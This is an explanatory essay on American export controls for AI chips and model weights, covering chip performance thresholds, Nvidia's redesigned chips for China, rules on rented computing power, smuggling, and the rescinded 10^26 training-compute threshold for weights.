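# Export controls on AI chips and models, and whether smaller open-weight models get around them

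## What export controls on AI cover, and the argument that open models defeat them

An export control requires a government licence before a listed item, technology or kind of access may go to certain countries or persons. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the advanced chips that developers use to build artificial intelligence (AI), and it later tried to extend them to AI models. China has drafted controls of its own. Most of these rules depend on thresholds, which are measured values above which an item is controlled. Critics doubt that thresholds can work when anyone can download a capable model for free and models small enough to run on a laptop keep improving.

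### Exports, licences and the agency in charge

The American rules rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, meaning commercial goods and technology that also have military, terrorist or weapons uses. According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), the State Department licenses arms sales, the Treasury runs sanctions, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use items through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Export Administration Regulations. The Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the most recent rule, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

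The legal meaning of "export" covers more than shipping goods. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sending a file abroad is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, called a "deemed export", and the law treats it as going to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Letting a foreign engineer inspect a controlled design, or explaining it to them aloud, counts as a release.

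The rules still apply after an item leaves the United States. They cover re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of end use or end user within one foreign country. A company that lawfully bought a server may therefore need a new licence to sell it across a border or to another customer in the same country. The regulations also cover some goods that were never in the United States, if their makers used specified American technology or software, which is how the United States controls chips from foreign factories.

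An item can fall under the regulations without needing a licence. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a classification number. Advanced AI chips, for example, are covered by entry 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. An exporter finds the entry that fits the item, then checks the destination, the customer and the intended use. If the combination requires a licence, the exporter applies for one, and officials decide under a stated policy that ranges from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. Unlisted items are classed as EAR99 and mostly don't need a licence, though, as Cremean notes, BIS can still restrict them for particular users and uses. Technology and software already available to the public fall outside the regulations, with narrow exceptions.

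### Models, weights and computation

An AI model is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of mathematical operations. Its developers first design how those operations are arranged, which is called the architecture, but the model produces nothing useful before training. Training feeds large quantities of data through the program and adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, until the outputs improve. The values that training gives the parameters are the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the weights are the part worth guarding because architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, and because anyone who copies the weights can send them anywhere in the world instantly.

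Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less computation than training it. Both are measured in FLOPs, arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. Chip thresholds mainly concern operations per second, while training thresholds count total operations. By a common rule of thumb, a model that uses all its parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word) needs six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and two per parameter for each token during inference. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, some 55 times fewer than the 10^26 at which the United States set its 2025 threshold for weights. Each token the model writes afterwards takes about 6 × 10^10. Training takes as much computation as writing thirty trillion tokens, which is why it requires a large cluster of chips,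 while a single user can run the model on one machine.

Serving millions of users still takes a lot of computing capacity. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights that same month so that other organisations could host and modify the model. That makes K3 an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, although its training data and code may remain private. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own or its partners' servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall published weights, and that users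 can get around a model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on data of their choosing.

### Four things a control can attach to

Export controls on AI targeted chips first. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and each one can only be in one place at a time. The October 2022 rule required licences to export advanced chips to China, and BIS extended the requirement to more destinations in 2023.

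A company that cannot buy chips may still rent them, since a customer in Shanghai can run a job in a data centre in another country without anything crossing the Chinese border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, goes after this second target. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. (The rule's text speaks of "Super Intelligence" and "SI" throughout, because an executive order substituted those terms for "AI".)

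Model weights are the third target of export controls, but the United States has withdrawn its control on them. The 2025 framework created a list entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, and required no licence for open-weight models. BIS never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule removed the entry for weights along with most of the rest of the framework.

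The remaining case is access to a hosted model, where the user sends questions and receives answers but not the weights. The 2025 framework deliberately left such access unrestricted so that the rest of the world could use the best American models. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It is debatable whether such access is an export at all, since a customer who receives answers does not obviously receive technology or source code.

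A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up two of these four points of control, because people no longer need its permission to hold the model or its servers to use it. That leaves only chips and chip rental, which is roughly why Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

### Two aims that can come apart

Officials have given two main reasons for the controls. One is to slow military rivals. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the 2022 chip rule as an attempt to keep certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced weapons modelling and advanced AI on their own, and lists the uses it feared: faster battlefield decisions, logistics, autonomous systems, electronic warfare, mass surveillance. The second reason is misuse by anybody, states and non-state groups alike. The same document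 cites intelligence assessments that AI could lower the barriers for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. (The statute adds a further goal, American technological leadership, which pulls in both directions: it is a reason to withhold technology from rivals and also a reason not to hobble American sellers.)

These two aims require different kinds of threshold. Rivalry depends on relative position, so a control that keeps a competitor a year behind works even though the competitor improves every month. Misuse depends on the absolute level of capability, so once a freely available model can guide an amateur through a dangerous task, the danger remains even if a better model exists elsewhere.

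Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report a joint British and American government test from July 2026 in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated, weakly defended corporate network. The attack would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3, an open model, completed it once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, succeeded six or seven times in ten. For someone worried about rivalry, this is a healthy American lead, but it is less reassuring about misuse because an attacker can try ten times. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such intrusions are no longer confined to a small set of closed models.

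Export controls also differ in whom they affect. A limit on chip exports may well hold back a foreign army's largest training runs, but it does not stop a criminal from running a downloaded model on a laptop. The June 2026 order, by contrast, cut foreign amateurs off from two very capable hosted models, but a state with its own AI laboratories had other options, and the order did not cover American criminals because they are not "foreign persons."

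### The circumvention argument

The case against the controls has several versions. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, starts from the 2025 framework's exemption for published weights, which left most open development outside the controls. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that Chinese developers cannot easily buy the newest training chips but can download and build on models that American laboratories trained on those chips. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a commentary, concludes that governments should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and impose serious costs.

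Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Published weights are outside the law's reach.
2. Developers can reproduce ability above a threshold in models below it.
3. They do so soon enough to matter.
4. The resulting models run on hardware that nobody controls.

The first premise depends on current law, which governments can change. A change would bind American developers more easily than a company like Moonshot, which publishes from China.

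The strength of the second premise depends on the kind of threshold. If a government sets the threshold at an amount of training computation, a developer with better methods can get the same ability with less computation and stay under it. One such method is distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up part of the other's ability. But a government can also base the threshold on what a model can do in tests, whatever its size. A model that reproduces the dangerous ability is then over the threshold by definition, so the premise no longer applies. The critic then has to rely on the first premise, or on the practical difficulty of testing and policing every release.

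Critics often pass over the third premise, which seems a mistake, because delay was always part of the official purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that one benefit of its 2025 framework was time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and to develop protections, before the most advanced weights spread around the world. Showing that open or small models eventually match a frontier model's abilities does not refute such a policy. Its value depends on how long they take to do so and what governments and defenders can do in the meantime.

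*Small models, big threats* (2026) directly supports the fourth. It compares data-centre chips, many of them under American export restrictions, with the processors in Apple's MacBook laptops, which are unrestricted, and concludes that the laptops can run many advanced and potentially dangerous models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a research paper with the same title as the LessWrong essay, adds that free tools already let people run quantized models, whose weights take up fewer bits each, on consumer hardware. Such use bypasses cloud companies and whatever monitoring they do. This evidence concerns one person running one copy. An intelligence service that wants to run a hundred thousand copies around the clock needs data centres, and the chip controls still apply there.

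### Open is not the same as small

Much of the argument's appeal comes from confusing open models, whose weights are publicly available, with small models, which need relatively little computing power to run. In practice, a small model has up to about 30 billion parameters.

The strongest open models are large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even heavily compressed to four bits per weight, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than any laptop's memory. A 30-billion-parameter model compressed the same way takes up 15 gigabytes and fits in a good laptop's memory. But many small models are weak, and a model that runs anywhere doesn't undermine an export control if it lacks the capabilities the control was meant to restrict.

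The circumvention argument requires all four premises to be true of the same model at the same time. K3 does well on the first and arguably meets the second and third, but people without access to serious hardware cannot run it. A small open model easily meets the first and fourth, but it may not be capable enough, or may become so too late. Evidence about one kind of model therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other. The two are connected, though, because once a large open model is public, anyone with moderate resources can distil a smaller one from it without asking its developer.

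## Chip controls: performance thresholds for hardware

Exporters determine whether an AI chip needs a licence by comparing its specifications with a few thresholds in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. BIS has changed those thresholds, and the specifications they apply to, several times since October 2022. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has redesigned its products for China almost as often.

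### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations (how many binary digits each number has). Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

Multiplying speed by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. Many chips can do twice as many operations per second when the numbers have half as many bits. Nvidia's H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits, and both give a TPP of 2,368. If the results differ, the highest one counts. Manufacturers often advertise speeds twice as high, which assume the chip can skip numbers that equal zero, but BIS disregards these.

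Performance density, which BIS added in 2023, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. The H100, its successor, has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4.

The table compares the main data-centre chips. Bandwidths are in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth | Link to other chips |
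|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,000 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,000 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 |

### Each threshold and the chip that fitted under it

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that both scored at least 4,800 on what BIS now calls TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS evidently had the A100 in mind, since that chip scores 4,992 and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

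Link speed matters because developers split a large training run among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links are slow, processors sit idle while they wait for data. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and the H800. The H800 kept the H100's full TPP, more than three times the TPP threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers had designed around the slower links.

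In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on links. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was 4,800 or more, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. The density test addresses a workaround in which a manufacturer could split a powerful chip into four smaller ones, each below 4,800, and sell the customer four times as many. Splitting a chip reduces its TPP and area in proportion, so its density stays the same.

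BIS also created a band just below these thresholds for chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a law firm's summary, explains that exporters had to notify BIS about these chips and could then use a new licence exception.

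Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, and a density of 2.9, below 3.2. To stay under these limits, Nvidia put about 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance on a chip of the same size, which wastes silicon. The revision therefore reduced the processing performance that a Chinese customer could buy in one chip. But BIS no longer limited the speed of links between chips, so the H20 got the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second, and its memory was faster than the H100's.

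Consumer graphics cards raised a different problem, because gamers buy millions of cards that can also run AI models. BIS exempted chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping chips above that threshold to China. The rule therefore restricted only the fastest gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,300. In response, Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

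### Why memory bandwidth matters for running models

Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 revision limited a chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between its memory and its processing units. Memory bandwidth is often the most important specification for running models.

To generate one token, a chip has to read every weight the model uses from memory and perform about two operations with each. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 60 gigabytes. The H100, which BIS banned, can read 60 gigabytes about 56 times a second, so it can generate at most 56 tokens a second for a single user. The H20, which BIS allowed, can generate up to 67, or 20 per cent more. Memory speed sets the limit, since the H20's processors could handle almost 2,500 tokens a second if the weights arrived fast enough.

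The H100 regains its advantage when many people use the model at once, because a chip can read the weights once and apply them to every user's next token. By the same simplified arithmetic, the H20's processors become the bottleneck at around 37 simultaneous users and the H100's at around 295. Long conversations change these figures, because the chip must also keep rereading a stored record of each one. TPP also matters more in training, because developers process huge batches of text together. The 2023 thresholds therefore made the H20 poor for training but left it very good for serving models.

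Bandwidth also affects training. According to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), faster memory lets developers train larger models, use each chip more efficiently and adopt memory-intensive designs that make models more capable.

BIS first controlled memory in December 2024, when it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits next to the processor in AI chips (Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) summarises the rule). The controls were aimed at Chinese chip designers, who needed to buy this memory from abroad. They did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling H20s to China.

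### From the H20 ban to H200 sales

In April 2025 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named company without changing the published rules. The letter covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. In July the administration told Nvidia it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged their own companies from buying the chip.

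On 8 December 2025, President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD could sell the MI325X, for a 25 per cent fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It kept the licence requirement but changed how officials review applications. They now review exports from the United States to China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They still apply a presumption of denial to chips that reach either limit and to shipments from third countries.

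BIS set these limits to fit chips it had already decided to allow. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by a data-centre contractor, gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, well within both limits. It lists the MI325X at 1,300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which works out to a TPP of 20,800, about one per cent below the ceiling. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well outside the limits. The B200, for instance, has a TPP of about 36,000.

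To get case-by-case review, an applicant has to promise to meet several conditions. American customers must have enough supply, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. The buyer must screen its customers, keep out military users and provide a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The total TPP of a product that goes to China may not exceed half the total that American customers have received since the product's launch, so a chip that has sold well for years has a large allowance. IAPS thinks that exports within this cap would still dramatically improve China's capabilities, and that the guidelines are tough but their enforcement is weak.

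If the buyer rents out computing power, one licence condition requires the applicant to verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model trained on rented H200s, because publication gives the weights to everyone. I know of no comparable restriction for chips obtained in other ways.

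Supporters of the sales argued that tighter controls push China to build its own chips sooner, while selling to it keeps it dependent on American technology. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a study of where the controls might go next, attributes this position to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among others. Opponents think the United States has a short period in which its lead in computing power could prove decisive, and that chip sales would waste that period. How much the H200 helps Chinese companies depends partly on what they use it for. An analyst cited in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* says that the chip's main strength is running language models and that Huawei's processors can already take over many of those tasks (Tao, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, 2026).

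The trade has since stopped, at least for now. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

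Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips abroad because BIS had published an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gets around this opinion, without quite abandoning it, by attaching the licence requirement to the chips rather than the rental. A licence is required for a "significant" volume of computing power, defined as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. The rule also covers customers headquartered elsewhere if their ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

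Morrison Foerster add several details that matter in practice:

- Data centres count together if their operators have networked them to share work as a unified whole.
- The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has received its chips.
- Putting the American chips inside a foreign-made server does not help, however small their share of its value.
- Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

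The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat. Officials will review other applications case by case.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. American companies that build data centres there are exempt if the exporters file reports. BIS also made it harder for chip designers in certain countries to have advanced processors manufactured abroad on the grounds that their designs fall outside the controls.

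Nvidia had begun to limit rentals before the rule came out. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company required its cloud partners to keep 51 per cent of their business non-Chinese. Tao reports that China's Ministry of Commerce objected to the American rule on 17 November, calling it interference in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies.

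### The rules in force in December 2026

After all these changes, the position is roughly this:

- Chips above the 2023 thresholds need a licence for China and for other countries that BIS lists for national-security, missile-technology or arms-embargo reasons. The five countries added in November need one too.
- A company with headquarters in China needs a licence for such chips even at its foreign offices and subsidiaries. This has been the law since November 2023, but BIS felt it necessary to say so again in May 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).
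- Officials presume that they will deny applications for China, except that they review exports from the United States case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- High-bandwidth memory is under control as a separate product.
- Supplying chips to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from arms-embargoed countries requires a licence.

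The controls still let a Chinese company's affiliate inside the United States buy advanced chips there without a licence, as Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). He expects Congress to pass three export-control measures before the end of the year, including one that would write the restrictions on Blackwell sales to China into law for at least 18 months.

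### Pooled chips and unknown uses

A threshold on the individual chip does not limit how many chips a company can buy. Seven H20s have slightly more TPP than one H100, and before April 2025 a Chinese company could legally buy as many H20s as it could afford. It would have needed more servers, electricity and networking, and some of the extra computing capacity would have sat idle while chips waited for data from each other. These drawbacks are a real handicap in competing to train the largest model, but much less of one in serving an existing model, because a company can run separate copies on separate machines that hardly need to communicate.

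The January cap and the November rule are attempts to limit the total, but a Chinese developer can still rent enough American computing power to train a good small model from scratch without triggering the November rule. At 16 bits, its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP amounts to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40 per cent of this peak, training the 30-billion-parameter model from the previous section on ten trillion tokens would take about ten weeks, while a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. BIS presumably accepts this, since it says it wants to obstruct the training and running of *advanced* models. Because of how the rule defines linked data centres, it also does not seem to cover a customer who rents from several unconnected sites, each below the threshold. That arrangement would suit someone who wants to run many copies of a finished model.

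Officials also cannot tell from a chip's specifications what it will run. An H200 can be used to recommend videos, forecast the weather, train a rival to the best American models or run a model someone else has published. The exemption for recommender systems depends on data-centre operators knowing what their customers are doing and reporting it honestly. The January rule's ban on military use has the same weakness, although the mandatory list of remote users gives investigators a starting point.

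A Chinese company that trained a model on rented chips in Malaysia last year still has the weights, and the November rule does not affect them. The rule also does not affect anyone who runs a published copy on a laptop or gaming card. Lowering the thresholds far enough to cover such hardware would be a very different policy and would burden ordinary buyers.

### Smuggling

The discussion so far assumes that chips go to the destinations declared in their paperwork. On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied that Nvidia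 had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. McGuire, drawing partly on reporting by the *New York Times*, describes how a newly formed Singaporean company took ownership of Megaspeed three weeks after BIS tightened the rules on sales to Chinese-owned firms. Four days later, in November 2023, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia partner. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It nevertheless won a commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in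 June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it with chips. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Rhodium Group reports that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, the register of foreign parties that need a licence for American goods.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the diverted chips. McGuire considers a count the most important thing the hearings could have established, but they did not produce one. In Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), *No Red Flags*, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip accounts for 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be between 750,000 and just over a million chips. That would make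 smuggling a major source of supply, though the estimate rests on the firm's own data. Downing reports that the price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million on China's black market by November, which suggests that smugglers can deliver the chips but not nearly enough to meet demand.

Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, at home or remotely. It estimates that the American advantage in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold if Washington enforced the rules on smuggling and rental and withdrew the H200 licences. By 2030 the advantage would depend mainly on how many chips China can make for itself, and could be anywhere from fivefold to seventeenfold.

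## Model controls: thresholds set by training compute

Chip controls don't restrict models that already exist, so BIS tried to license the weights themselves in the framework it published in January 2025. It set the licensing threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training.

### Counting the operations

The rule of thumb of six training operations per parameter per token is written C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. A technical note by the Bureau of Industry and Security derives the six from a single layer that connects I inputs to O outputs, with one weight per connection, so that N = I × O. To process a token, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight, or 2N. Training then works backwards through the layer. This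 takes twice as many operations, or 4N, because the computer must calculate both how the error depends on each weight and what error to pass back to the previous layer. The total is 6N per token and 6ND for the whole text.

Many recent models send each token through only some of their parameters, and N then stands for the active ones. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

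6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This estimate is about one-thirtieth of 10^26 operations. Chip time provides a rough check. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time, so the estimate implies they ran at 35 per cent of peak, which is plausible for a large run.

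Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is probably closer to the 10^26 threshold. If it uses the same share of its parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, training took about 2.8 × 10^25 operations. Both assumptions are guesses, but the estimate is well below the threshold. To reach 10^26 operations on that much text, K3 would have to use about 560 billion parameters per token, a fifth of the whole model.

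Small models will rarely cross such a threshold. A 30-billion-parameter model would need about 560 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10^26 operations, nearly forty times what DeepSeek used. A rule that counts only the compute used in a model's own training therefore exempts almost all small models, however capable they become.

### From a reporting duty to a licence

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold into American policy in October 2023. As Gupta and Reddie (2026) explain in *The LLM Mirage*, the order cited chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks but identified the models of concern by their training compute. Developers above the threshold had to report their training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government, but they did not need permission to train or export anything. For models trained mainly on biological sequences,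 such as DNA, the order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, so its drafters evidently knew that a narrow model could be dangerous with much less compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

By then BIS had turned the number into an export control. Entry 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, and exporters needed a licence to send them anywhere in the world. Officials would presume approval for 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, and denial for everyone else. Companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could use a licence exception to keep weights in most other places if they met security requirements. BIS exempted those companies' foreign employees from the deemed-export rule, so an American laboratory could have let its Indian or Chinese engineers work with the weights without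 a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two main reasons for choosing 10^26. Weights from smaller training runs were already stored all over the world, and foreign developers offered similar models, so a licence requirement would have achieved little. Government experts also agreed that the next generation of models, at 10^26, would make it significantly easier to threaten American security. BIS admitted that models below the threshold had already "shown concerning capabilities". The threshold therefore depended at least partly on which models officials could still hope to control, and not only on which models were dangerous.

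When the rule came out, the threshold was slightly above the compute used to train the industry's largest models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), a paper from the following month, reported that no known model exceeded it.

### What entry 4E091 covered

BIS wrote the entry to cover models trained abroad. If a developer outside the United States used chips subject to American export controls to train a closed model with at least 10^26 operations, American rules applied to the weights wherever they were. BIS reasoned that nobody could train such a model without advanced chips, and that foreign developers generally used chips made with American technology. Fine-tuning or compressing the model afterwards on uncontrolled hardware did not exempt it. On paper, a Chinese laboratory that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence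 to send the weights to its own office in Singapore, though it is hard to see how BIS would have detected the transfer.

BIS also warned American cloud companies that if they trained a controlled model for the local subsidiary of a company from outside the partner countries, they should ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. A cloud company that ignored the risk might be aiding a violation.

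Published weights were exempt because BIS judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. According to the text of the entry, a private model built on a published one also stayed exempt unless its developer added more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations of training, or more than a quarter of a benchmark figure explained below, whichever was higher. (The introduction to the rule gives the first number as 2 × 10^25, apparently by mistake.) This allowance mattered only for very large open models, since the total still had to reach 10^26. A company could have added about 29 times DeepSeek-V3's original training to that model, and kept the resulting weights private, before the total reached 10^26.

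BIS also anticipated distillation. If more than ten per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished text generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that text to the model's total. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add all the operations spent on training it. A 30-billion-parameter model with 1.8 × 10^24 operations of its own would have needed a licence if a fifth of its training text came from a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26.

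This provision was a serious attempt to keep capable models from falling under the threshold, but it had two large gaps. Developers who distilled from an open model did not have to count that model's training compute. The provision also covered only unpublished text, so developers could avoid it by publishing the text or by using a collection someone else had published.

### A threshold that could rise

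The rule also provided for raising the threshold as open models improved. The Bureau of Industry and Security saw no point in guarding a closed model weaker than one anybody could download, since an adversary would have no reason to steal it. The Bureau therefore promised in the rule's introduction to exempt closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model".

Under the entry, the effective threshold is 10^26 operations or C*, whichever is larger. C* is the number of operations needed, using the most efficient *published* methods, to train a model that matches the best open one on a range of common benchmarks. The quarter allowed to derived models is also calculated from C*. To give exporters certainty, BIS specified that C* should not fall when methods improve.

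Suppose a developer releases an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and no published method could match it with fewer. The threshold rises to 3 × 10^26, and closed models trained with less need no licence. If the developer instead gets the same performance from 5 × 10^25 operations and publishes its methods, C* is at most 5 × 10^25 and the threshold stays at 10^26. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would then still need a licence, even if it performed worse than the open one.

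So the rule's wording, read literally, does not achieve the aim stated in its introduction. It releases closed models from control when open developers use a lot of compute but does very little when they use it efficiently, although efficient open models do most to undermine a compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train and came with a detailed technical report, would not have moved the threshold however good it was. Officials might have fixed this in guidance, because exporters could rely on technical opinions from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, but the rule ended before this could be tested.

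### Rescission, and the powers that remain

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework and planned to replace it. The press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), says the framework burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. It does not criticize the control on weights or the 10^26 threshold.

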